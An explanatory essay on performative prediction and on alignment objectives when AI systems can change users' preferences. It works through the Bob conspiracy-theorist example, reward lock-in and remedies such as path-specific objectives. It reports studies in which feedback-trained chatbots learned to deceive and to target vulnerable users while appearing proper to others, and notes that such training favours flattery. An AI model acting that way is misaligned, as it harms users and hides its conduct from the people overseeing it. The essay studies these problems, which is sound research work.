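*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal work on forecasts that change their own outcomes to 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which some voters join the side that a poll shows winning and others rally to the underdog. Let $\hat y$ be the published forecast and $R(\hat y)$ the result that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if $\hat y=R(\hat y)$. All three argued that such a forecast exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

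Simon's argument can be shown on a graph of $R$, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, both running from 0% to 100%. The forecast and the result are equal along the diagonal. The graph of $R$ starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

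In a hypothetical election, a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters favor the expected winner, so each point the forecast is above 50% adds 0.4 points to her vote. If a pollster publishes 55%, she gets 57%, and if he publishes 57%, she gets 57.8%. A forecast of 58.3% would be accurate, because publishing it would give her 58.3% of the vote.

Now suppose some of the candidate's supporters stay home when they think she is sure to win. She gets 65% of the vote after any forecast up to 60%, and 55% after any higher one. The result drops abruptly once the forecast passes 60%, and no published forecast can be right.

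This answers Morgenstern only in part. A correct forecast may exist, but the pollster can find it only by knowing how voters react. Publishing the correct forecast also added more than three points to the candidate's vote, so the forecast was not neutral.

### Models that fit the data they produce

Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that does something instead of reporting it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that saying "I apologise" is itself an apology. Before 2020, MacKenzie had applied the word to economic theories such as the option formula.

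While the pollster publishes one number for everyone, a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from features such as age or viewing history. People may change those features as well as the outcome. The model may also be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacts to it.

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map $\mathcal D$ gives, for each $\theta$, the data that the world produces once somebody deploys that model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how wrong the model is about a data point $z$. Ordinary training looks for the lowest average loss on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model, so what counts is the average loss after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

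$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A team can check whether a model is stable by training a new model on the data it already has and seeing whether the new one does better. Optimality is much harder to check, because data collected under one model don't show what the data would look like under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model even though a better one may exist.

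### When retraining settles

Suppose a team deploys a model, collects the data it produces, fits the best model to those data, deploys that one, and so on. A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, because retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how far the distribution of the data moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance moved is the average distance the data points would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one.

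The slope of the loss determines which way training adjusts the parameters. A one-unit shift in a data point changes this slope by at most the constant $\beta$.

The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A loss with a large $\gamma$ is shaped like a steep bowl, and a slight tilt moves its lowest point much less than it would in a shallow bowl.

Together, these constants limit how much one deployment can affect the next. A one-unit change in the deployed model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. That change in slope moves the next model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of about a thousand. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if the loss lacks either property,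 or the data respond too strongly, retraining may never converge.

### A stable model with a high loss

This invented example satisfies the condition but has a bad outcome. Ruth's feed predicts that viewers like her will each watch $\theta$ minutes of talk shows a day. A higher prediction gives talk shows more space on the page, so average viewing is $10+0.5\theta$. Promotion also makes viewing vary more, since some people ignore the shows and others watch for hours, so the variance is $1+0.25\theta^2$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1. If the distribution of viewing shifts and stretches but keeps its shape, $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.71, so retraining must converge.

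For any fixed set of data, the average is the prediction with the lowest squared error, so each round of retraining sets $\theta$ to the previous round's average viewing.

| Prediction $\theta$ | Average viewing | Variance | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 25.5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 57.25 | 31.75 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 77.56 | 39.56 |
| 20 (where it settles) | 20 | 101 | 50.5 |

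At 20, viewers watch exactly 20 minutes on average, and retraining changes nothing. But the loss is as high as when the model predicted zero, because individual viewers now differ so much. The loss is half the sum of the variance and the squared gap between average and prediction, which gives

$$PR(\theta)=\tfrac12\big[1+0.25\theta^2+(10-0.5\theta)^2\big]=50.5-5\theta+0.25\theta^2.$$

This is lowest at $\theta=10$, where it equals 25.5. The stable model's prediction exactly matches the average outcome, but deploying the model has made outcomes much harder to predict.

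Retraining reaches the best model, which predicts 10 minutes, after one round, but the next round replaces it. With 10 deployed, viewers average 15 minutes, and on those data a prediction of 15 would have a loss of only 13. The team deploys 15 expecting that loss, but the actual loss is 31.75 because viewing times change again.

Once the team predicts 20, it can't tell from its data that going back to 10 would lower the loss. On those data, a prediction of 10 would have a loss of 100.5, about twice the current loss. If the team deployed it anyway, viewers would change and the loss would fall to 25.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second effect steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. Moving from 20 to 10 adds 50 to the loss through learning and subtracts 75 through steering.

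The same kind of stability can hide much greater harm. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the record confirms the estimate, and retraining on such records gives no reason to revise it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stable models lie close to the best ones under certain assumptions. In the talk-show example, the two are far apart because the prediction strongly affects how much viewers differ. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining settled far from the optimum, or did not settle, under simple and realistic reactions to the model. A team therefore can't assume that retraining will bring its model close to the best one.

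### People who remember earlier models

In the basic framework, the population has no memory. A team that deploys the same model twice gets the same data both times, whatever it deployed in between. Real users, however, are still affected by earlier models. On X, for example, switching the algorithmic feed off did not undo the changes in opinion that switching it on had caused, which a memoryless distribution map cannot reproduce. Researchers have therefore studied "stateful" versions, in which the data depend on the whole history of deployed models.

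Memory can make a good model look bad in a short trial. Suppose that Ruth's feed has settled at 20 and the team tries 10, but each week viewers move only a fifth of the way towards their new habits. After one week they average 19 minutes, and the variance has fallen only from 101 to 86. The new model's loss is 83.5, against 50.5 for the old one, so the team will probably stop the trial. If the trial continued, the new model would first have a lower loss than the old one in the fifth week, and its loss would approach 25.5. A month of zero inflation misleads Sargent's government for the same reason.

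Waiting longer before retraining helps in this example because viewers have time to finish adjusting. Tijana Zrnic and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning can become more stable when models and people change at clearly different speeds.

### Performative power

A firm that can hardly affect people has little to gain from steering them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move a population:

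$$P=\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[d(x_i,\,x_i^{a})\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s current data, $x_i^{a}$ is what her data would be if the firm took action $a$, such as deploying a new ranking, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The formula averages the change over all $n$ people and takes the largest average that any available action could produce. An investigator chooses whom and what to measure, such as the minutes viewers spend on political videos or the length and style of what creators make.

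The measure doesn't require knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it. It also bounds how much a firm can gain by steering as well as learning. If a one-unit change in the data changes the loss by at most $L$, a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most $4LP$ above the lowest possible. When $P$ is close to zero, a firm therefore loses little by ignoring its own influence.

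Hardt and colleagues studied what gives a firm power in a theoretical model where people change their features to get a favourable decision. A person will do so only if the service's advantage over her best alternative outweighs the effort. If a platform is worth 10 to a creator and a rival site is worth 8, she will put in at most 2 worth of effort to satisfy the platform's rule. Personalisation increases the firm's power because a common rule mainly moves people near its cut-off, while a personal rule can push each person as far as she is willing to go.

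Competition reduces a firm's power to change the people it makes predictions about. In a model where two firms offer the same service and people freely choose the better deal, each firm's power can fall to zero. Real users have followers and habits that make switching harder, so this result shows the direction of the effect more than its size.

Measuring $P$ exactly would mean trying every possible action, but the effect of any single action gives a lower bound. The researchers propose changing the order in which a platform displays items. Suppose that 40% of viewers open a clip in the top position and 25% open it when it swaps places with the clip below. The swap changes viewing by 15 percentage points, so the platform can shift viewing by at least that much. Economists had already estimated such position effects for search advertisements, and the method reuses their estimates. The method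 assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another watches, which is doubtful when friends share videos.

A later experiment tested this directly, using a browser extension that rearranged people's search results at random. This let the researchers measure, without the search company's help, how the order affected clicks. Such experiments provide good evidence that platforms direct attention, but they do not show whether people's preferences change.

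A firm can also influence people through what it tells them about its model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that people react to the model they see, which need not be the one the firm uses. Their example is an airline that shows one price on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. To illustrate with invented numbers, 100 people buy at a base price of $100, and each dollar off the advertised price attracts one more person. An honest airline earns at most $10,000. One that advertises $80 and charges $120 earns $14,400 if all 120 people it attracts still buy. The researchers proved that a firm can always do at least as well with two models as with one, and they argue that a firm's concern for its reputation won't protect users enough.

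### Stability when influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only weak influence. Researchers write $\rho$ for the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and several 2026 papers examine what happens when $\rho \ge 1$.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, showed that a stable model may then exist but be extremely hard to find. With one parameter, Simon's picture suggests an easy search by testing the middle of the range, checking whether the result lies above or below the diagonal, and discarding half the range each time. This shortcut doesn't work for models with many parameters. The problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists. It remains hard even when the loss is squared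 error, the data respond linearly to the model, and $\rho$ is only slightly above 1.

This result concerns the worst case, and the researchers also found fast methods for $\rho$ extremely close to 1. But it means we can't expect a cleverer form of retraining to always find a stable model. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar limit for methods that predict a range of values meant to contain the true outcome a set share of the time, such as 90%. In its framework, no method can guarantee that share once the sensitivity reaches 1.

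Sometimes no stable model exists, for the same reason that no correct forecast existed in the second election. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and researchers in Wisconsin found a jump in graduation at the cut-off. In an extreme case, a pupil gets help and graduates if her predicted chance is 50% or less, and otherwise gets no help and fails. If the model predicts 0%, she graduates, so retraining changes the prediction to 100%. She then fails, so retraining changes it back to 0%, and the cycle never ends.

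In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by using a mixture, choosing at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm yields a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. The proof needs no assumption about how people react because both definitions compare the deployed models with a single alternative on the same data. The result also covers populations with memory.

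In the school example, training on all past data instead of only the latest is enough to stop the predictions from swinging between 0 and 1. They run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, and settle around one half, although the pupil still gets help in some rounds and not in others.

Every round requires a deployment, however, and a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo therefore introduced a method that needs fewer deployments, roughly $d\log(1/\eta)$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerated error of $\eta$. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% doubles that number, whereas under earlier methods it grew as a power of $1/\eta$. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when the error must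 be small. The method is practical for a model with ten parameters but would take far too long for one with millions. When $\rho$ is at most 1, a team can average the models in the mixture the method produces to get a single stable model.

A stable mixture can still perform poorly. In the talk-show example, a feed that predicts 10 on half of all days and 30 on the others is stable by the earlier paper's definition. Average viewing is 20 minutes, and no single prediction would have done better on the resulting data. Yet the mixture's loss is 75.5, which is 50% higher than the stable single model's. Ordinary retraining would settle at 20, but a guarantee of stability alone would not rule out this mixture.

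### Which signals survive retraining

If influence is strong, one might expect a feed to end up reflecting only its own past choices. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that this need not happen. He assumes that viewing has a part $s$ that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and a part that grows in proportion $b$ to the prediction. He also adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. Retraining then follows

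$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{s+b\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Setting $s=10$ and $b=0.5$ with no penalty reproduces the talk-show example. With $b=1.5$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit, starting 0, 10, 25, 47.5. Adding a penalty of $\delta=2$ changes them to 0, 3.3, 5, 5.8, and they settle at 6.7. Predictions for a video with twice the quality settle at 13.3. Both predictions are far too low, since viewers actually watch 20 and 40 minutes, but the better video still scores twice as high, and a feed needs only the right order to rank them.

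Machine-learning engineers usually add such penalties to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on itself. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that forcing stability in this way can destroy the meaningful solutions. Their warning is compatible with Hardt's result, because that result depends on a particular form of response that preserves the signal.

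In his model, a team can also measure its influence from two rounds of retraining. The predictions above rose by 3.33 and then by 1.67, so the second rise was 0.5 times the first. Multiplying that ratio by $1+\delta$ gives $b=1.5$, and the team can then work out $s$. The method fails if something else changes between the rounds, such as an election that makes viewers more interested in politics.

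The ranking is correct only if all videos respond equally to promotion. Suppose a repair video has $s=10$ and gains nothing from promotion, while a talk show has $s=5$ and $b=2$. With the same penalty, their scores settle at 3.3 and 5, so the feed puts the talk show first. Hardt's equations allow for such differences and show that a feed can favour videos that gain more from promotion over those people would have watched anyway. If a year of promotion also changes Ruth's underlying interest in talk shows, then $s$ is no longer a stable signal.

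Hardt extends the analysis to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. Human text provides a stable signal, so if enough of it stays in the training mixture, the first model's influence fades over successive rounds.

### A loss function from outside

All of these results compare models by a loss function that somebody chose beforehand, so even the optimal model may be bad for the people it predicts.

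Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues restate a loan example from Perdomo and colleagues in which applicants become more likely to repay when the bank's model predicts a high chance of repayment, and less likely when it predicts a low one. In a version with invented numbers, stronger applicants would repay 70% of the time and weaker ones 30% if the model had no influence. These rates become 75% and 25% under the stable model, and about 77% and 23% under the optimal model. The optimal model has the lower loss (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people more predictable, partly by causing more defaults among weaker applicants. It increases the bank's influence on applicants, whereas the optimal model in the talk-show example reduced the feed's influence.

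Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute over how to respond to such effects. On the "mitigation" view, modellers should predict people's reactions and correct for them. On the "appraisal" view, modellers should judge the effects and may welcome good ones, such as a warning that prevents a readmission. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, since mitigation may give up real benefits and appraisal may let modellers' values undermine the credibility of their predictions. Either way, somebody has to decide which outcomes are good, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

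Retraining changes the model's parameters $\theta$ but not the loss $\ell$. When YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, it moved from one performative prediction problem to another, a change the theory does not explain. The theory could include the team by letting its choice of loss depend on what it has seen. At a combined fixed point, the model would fit the data it helps produce, and the team would see those data and keep its objective. Ruth's feed could be at such a point in December, with accurate predictions, high watch time and a team that no longer wants anything else. Stability would not show that the team had chosen well, just as it did not for the feed that settled at 20.

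## Objectives when preferences can be changed

The theory of performative prediction takes its loss function as given. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want, usually bases its measure of success on people's preferences. Developers find out what users want and train a system to provide it. But if the system can change what users want, users may approve of a behaviour at one time and object to it at another, and the system's actions affect which judgement it gets. Bowles raised a similar problem for markets in his work on endogenous preferences, and alignment researchers have since stated it formally.

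### A model in which the judge can change

The usual model of a system that makes a series of decisions is a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action $a$, the world moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

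In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues extended this model to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

$$M=\langle S,\,\Theta,\,A,\,T,\,\{R_\theta\}\rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function

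$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person. The system's action $a_t$ can therefore change the person as well as the world.

Any version of the person can score any step, including steps taken while she is in a different state. For example, Ruth in January can have a view about what her feed should show her in December. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the reward functions of all the versions she could become. Preferences can change without creating this ambiguity. If Ruth in January is happy for the feed to follow whatever tastes she later acquires, and Ruth in December agrees, the team has no conflict to settle.

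### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. Doing nothing leaves him as he originally was or returns him to that state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
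| Bob as he was originally | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's total approval, judged at each step by the preferences he has at that step. Showing him conspiracy content scores −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and 100 at every later step. Doing nothing scores 10 at every step. Over two steps, showing the content totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises this objective is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects at the start.

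The example is normatively ambiguous because ten steps of conspiracy content are worth −1,000 by Bob's original standard and 1,000 by his later one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-run engagement come close to maximising a user's approval at each moment, because each click reflects her tastes when she makes it.

The argument that the system should change Bob because 800 is better than 100 assumes, even if the scores are right, that the two versions of Bob score on a common scale, so that one's 100 can cancel the other's −100. Bob could also exaggerate. If he knew that the system would add up the scores, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to protect himself. His later self could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

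The conspiracy theories are presumably false, so we could judge the system by what Bob would want if he had accurate beliefs. This test would settle many real cases, but not Ruth's, because she could prefer talk shows to bicycle repair without believing anything false.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while tired, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants more. Her scores and the effects of the trainer's actions are identical to those in Bob's case, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. An objective based only on these numbers must treat both cases the same. Someone could add the distinguishing feature to the description, but would first have to decide what it is.

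### Judging by a person's initial preferences

The system would not change Bob's preferences if it always used his original scores. More generally, one might expect a system that ignores later changes in a person's preferences to have no reason to cause those changes.

The result depends on when developers record those preferences. If they survey Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to draw him back in if he loses interest, because his new wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Surveying him again every month may not help, since he will repeat his earlier answer if the system never lets him lose interest. They also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial judgements may encourage those patterns,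 even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences may also have to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it. By his initial preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him even after he becomes a poet, although he then scores each further step at −10.

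### Eight candidate objectives

The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in her early preferences, and may still change her |
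| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better preferences, and may still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the present step | Can still change her, and limits what the system can do |
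| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward looks attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but it favours showing Bob conspiracy content even when the horizon is a single step, because Bob has already changed by the time he gives his verdict. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. An answer may already have influenced people by the time they judge it, so training can favour flattery, a confident tone or leaving out inconvenient facts.

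ParetoUD, one of the two objectives the paper itself proposes, accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his original self scores any conspiracy content below doing nothing. A rule this strict could also prevent a teaching or therapy system from doing what people want it for, if even one version of the student or patient would object.

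These examples are simple and invented. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues only suggest that no objective is right for every setting. They also point out that, without a theory of whose preferences count, people still manage to help friends whose preferences are changing. An AI system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an objective that is correct in every case.

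### Why a fuller description of the person isn't enough

An engineer might object that this needs no new theory. She could treat Bob's preferences as part of the state of the world, like the temperature of a room, and use a single reward function that depends on them. This is the sceptics' suggestion of adding an equation for whatever the model has left out.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the larger model still has to score the step in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the score is based on his preferences at that moment, the model uses the real-time objective, which favours changing him. If the model doesn't specify whose preferences to use, the problem remains unsolved. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once somebody has chosen an objective for a changing person, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it exactly by keeping the whole history in its state and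 giving one reward at the end. But somebody must first decide whose judgement determines that reward.

### Experiments on simulated users

An objective may favour changing people even if the system never learns to do so. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested this on simulated users, whose responses they could program and whose preferences they could observe directly.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, called an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's score but its training method doesn't lead it to learn that behaviour. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and becomes easier to predict. That prediction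 adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next round's error.

Programs given ordinary training made accurate predictions. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The resulting programs often made the false prediction, although their measure of success was the same. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce its current error, whereas the selection step compares programs after many rounds and so favours those that made their own task easier.

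In a simulated news recommender, the same change in training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had programmed the users to be influenceable, so the result shows that changing the training method can increase influence, but not how easily real readers change. A platform that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the one with the highest engagement is also selecting systems by their results. If the tests last long enough for users to change, the platform could favour a version that changes them, even if each version was trained only to predict the next click.

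The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that no program would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a team could foresee such changes before deploying a system. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how the users' preferences would change under a new recommender. Its predictions were almost as good as those of a model that was given the true rules governing how the users' preferences changed. But the researchers assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices, which a real platform would have to estimate.

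Williams and Carroll (2024) moved from recommenders to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

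Manipulation that targets only vulnerable users is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Average satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, since the manipulated users approve. The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but finding out what share of real users are vulnerable requires experiments on real people.

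Users in these simulations could do little to protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modelled users who click less often once their opinions have moved too far from where they started. They proved that this can limit the drift. In a version of their model with no social network and invented numbers, a user who starts at 0 and always clicks on content at 1 ends up at about 0.29, while one who stops clicking returns to 0. The model assumes that users notice the drift and that their original opinions keep pulling them back. But Ruth doesn't object to her new tastes, and on X, changed opinions outlasted the algorithmic feed.

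### Shorter horizons

The most obvious remedy is to stop a system from counting rewards far in the future. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by changing Bob, because his first objection outweighs the little later approval it counts. Some influence also takes many steps, so a system trained with a shorter horizon can't learn it.

Carroll and colleagues analysed a class of simple cases in 2024 in which long horizons make the problem worse. The person has two possible cognitive states, and once the system has changed her she can't change back. If her average reward after the change can be higher than under any policy that leaves her unchanged, changing her is the best policy under the real-time objective whenever the horizon is long enough.

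But a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a feed receives a reward of 10 each day for showing honest news. Clickbait brings 12 on the first day, but readers then lose trust in the feed, and whatever it shows brings only 2 a day. A feed that maximizes reward over one day should show clickbait, while one that maximizes it over two days should show news, for a total of 20 instead of 14. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The best horizon depends on whether the harm reduces the reward. A longer horizon helps with clickbait because readers who lose trust click less, but it makes matters worse in Bob's case because he becomes more satisfied.

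It can also be hard to tell how far into the future a system is effectively optimizing. When Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, it rewarded long-term effects even though each program was trained to reduce only its current error.

### Penalties for induced shifts

A team can instead keep the long horizon and penalise changes in preferences. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues defined a set of "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust, and measured how far a recommender's effects departed from them. One such set was whatever change would occur under their baseline of random recommendations. If $x_t$ is the item the user chose, $u_t$ her preferences under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would otherwise have had, the measure is

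$$D=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Suppose Ruth chooses a talk show that she now scores at 4 but would have scored at 1 without the feed. That choice adds 3 to $D$. It would add nothing if she would have scored the show at 4 anyway, however much her other tastes had changed. $D$ measures how much the feed's apparent success depends on having changed her.

In the simulation, a recommender trained on long-run engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

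Because no list of safe shifts will be complete, the penalty also discourages harmless and even welcome changes. If the feed introduces Ruth to chamber music and she comes to love it, the measure counts that against the feed, just as it does with the talk shows. A larger penalty prevents more manipulation, but it also makes the feed less likely to introduce people to new things they would come to love.

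### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a more selective remedy. A recommendation can raise Ruth's watch time directly, because she enjoys the video, or indirectly, by changing her tastes so that she watches more later. A path-specific objective counts only effects along permitted causal paths. It treats her preferences as a "delicate" part of the state and calculates the reward in a simulation where they develop as they would have under a default action.

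In an invented example, a talk show adds 5 minutes to Ruth's viewing today and, by changing her tastes, 20 more next month. A repair video adds 8 minutes today and nothing later. An ordinary long-run objective ranks the talk show higher, by 25 minutes to 8. The path-specific objective leaves out the 20 minutes that come from her changed tastes, so it ranks the repair video higher, by 8 minutes to 5.

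This method removes the incentive to change Ruth but doesn't penalise changing her. Krueger and colleagues think this is often an advantage, since people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. But the feed may still change her by accident. If the talk show added 9 minutes today, the feed would show it under the path-specific objective, and her tastes would change just the same. Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that such side effects can matter in many real settings, and give the path-specific researchers' own recommender simulation as an example.

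The method also requires a causal model that separates the minutes Ruth watches because she likes a video from those she watches because the feed has changed her. Sharma and colleagues' shopping study showed how hard it is to isolate a recommender's effect even on clicks, which a company can observe.

### Bounded influence and the choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on how much. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy for comparison. The gap between the preferences expected under each at time $t$ is

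$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

$B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap on the gap at each step.

Suppose talk shows would make up 20% of what Ruth wants to watch under the baseline. Under the feed, this share rises by 2 percentage points a month for five months. The monthly gaps from the baseline are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, which add up to 30. A cap of 10 on each month's gap would allow this, but a budget of 25 for their sum would not. A small permanent change would also exceed the budget eventually, because the gap is counted every month. A lasting gap of 2 points would do so in the thirteenth month.

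Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the gap at any one time, so the feed could move Ruth by the full 10 points in a single month. The formula also compares expected preferences, so if a policy were equally likely to push Ruth far towards talk shows or just as far away from them, the expected change could be zero.

They add other limits. One requires a person to endorse, at the end, how the system has treated her. Alone, this would allow what happened to Bob, who is happy as a conspiracy theorist, so the limit on influence has to rule out such cases. Another limit would prevent the system from making factual errors worse, which might protect Bob but would not help Ruth. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and report no experiments.

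Their limits measure influence relative to a baseline, and they acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a value judgement. For a tutoring system, they suggest comparing a student's development with what it would have been under a human tutor. They also note that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. If a gambler's habit would get steadily worse without the system, a strict limit on influence would keep the system from helping him much.

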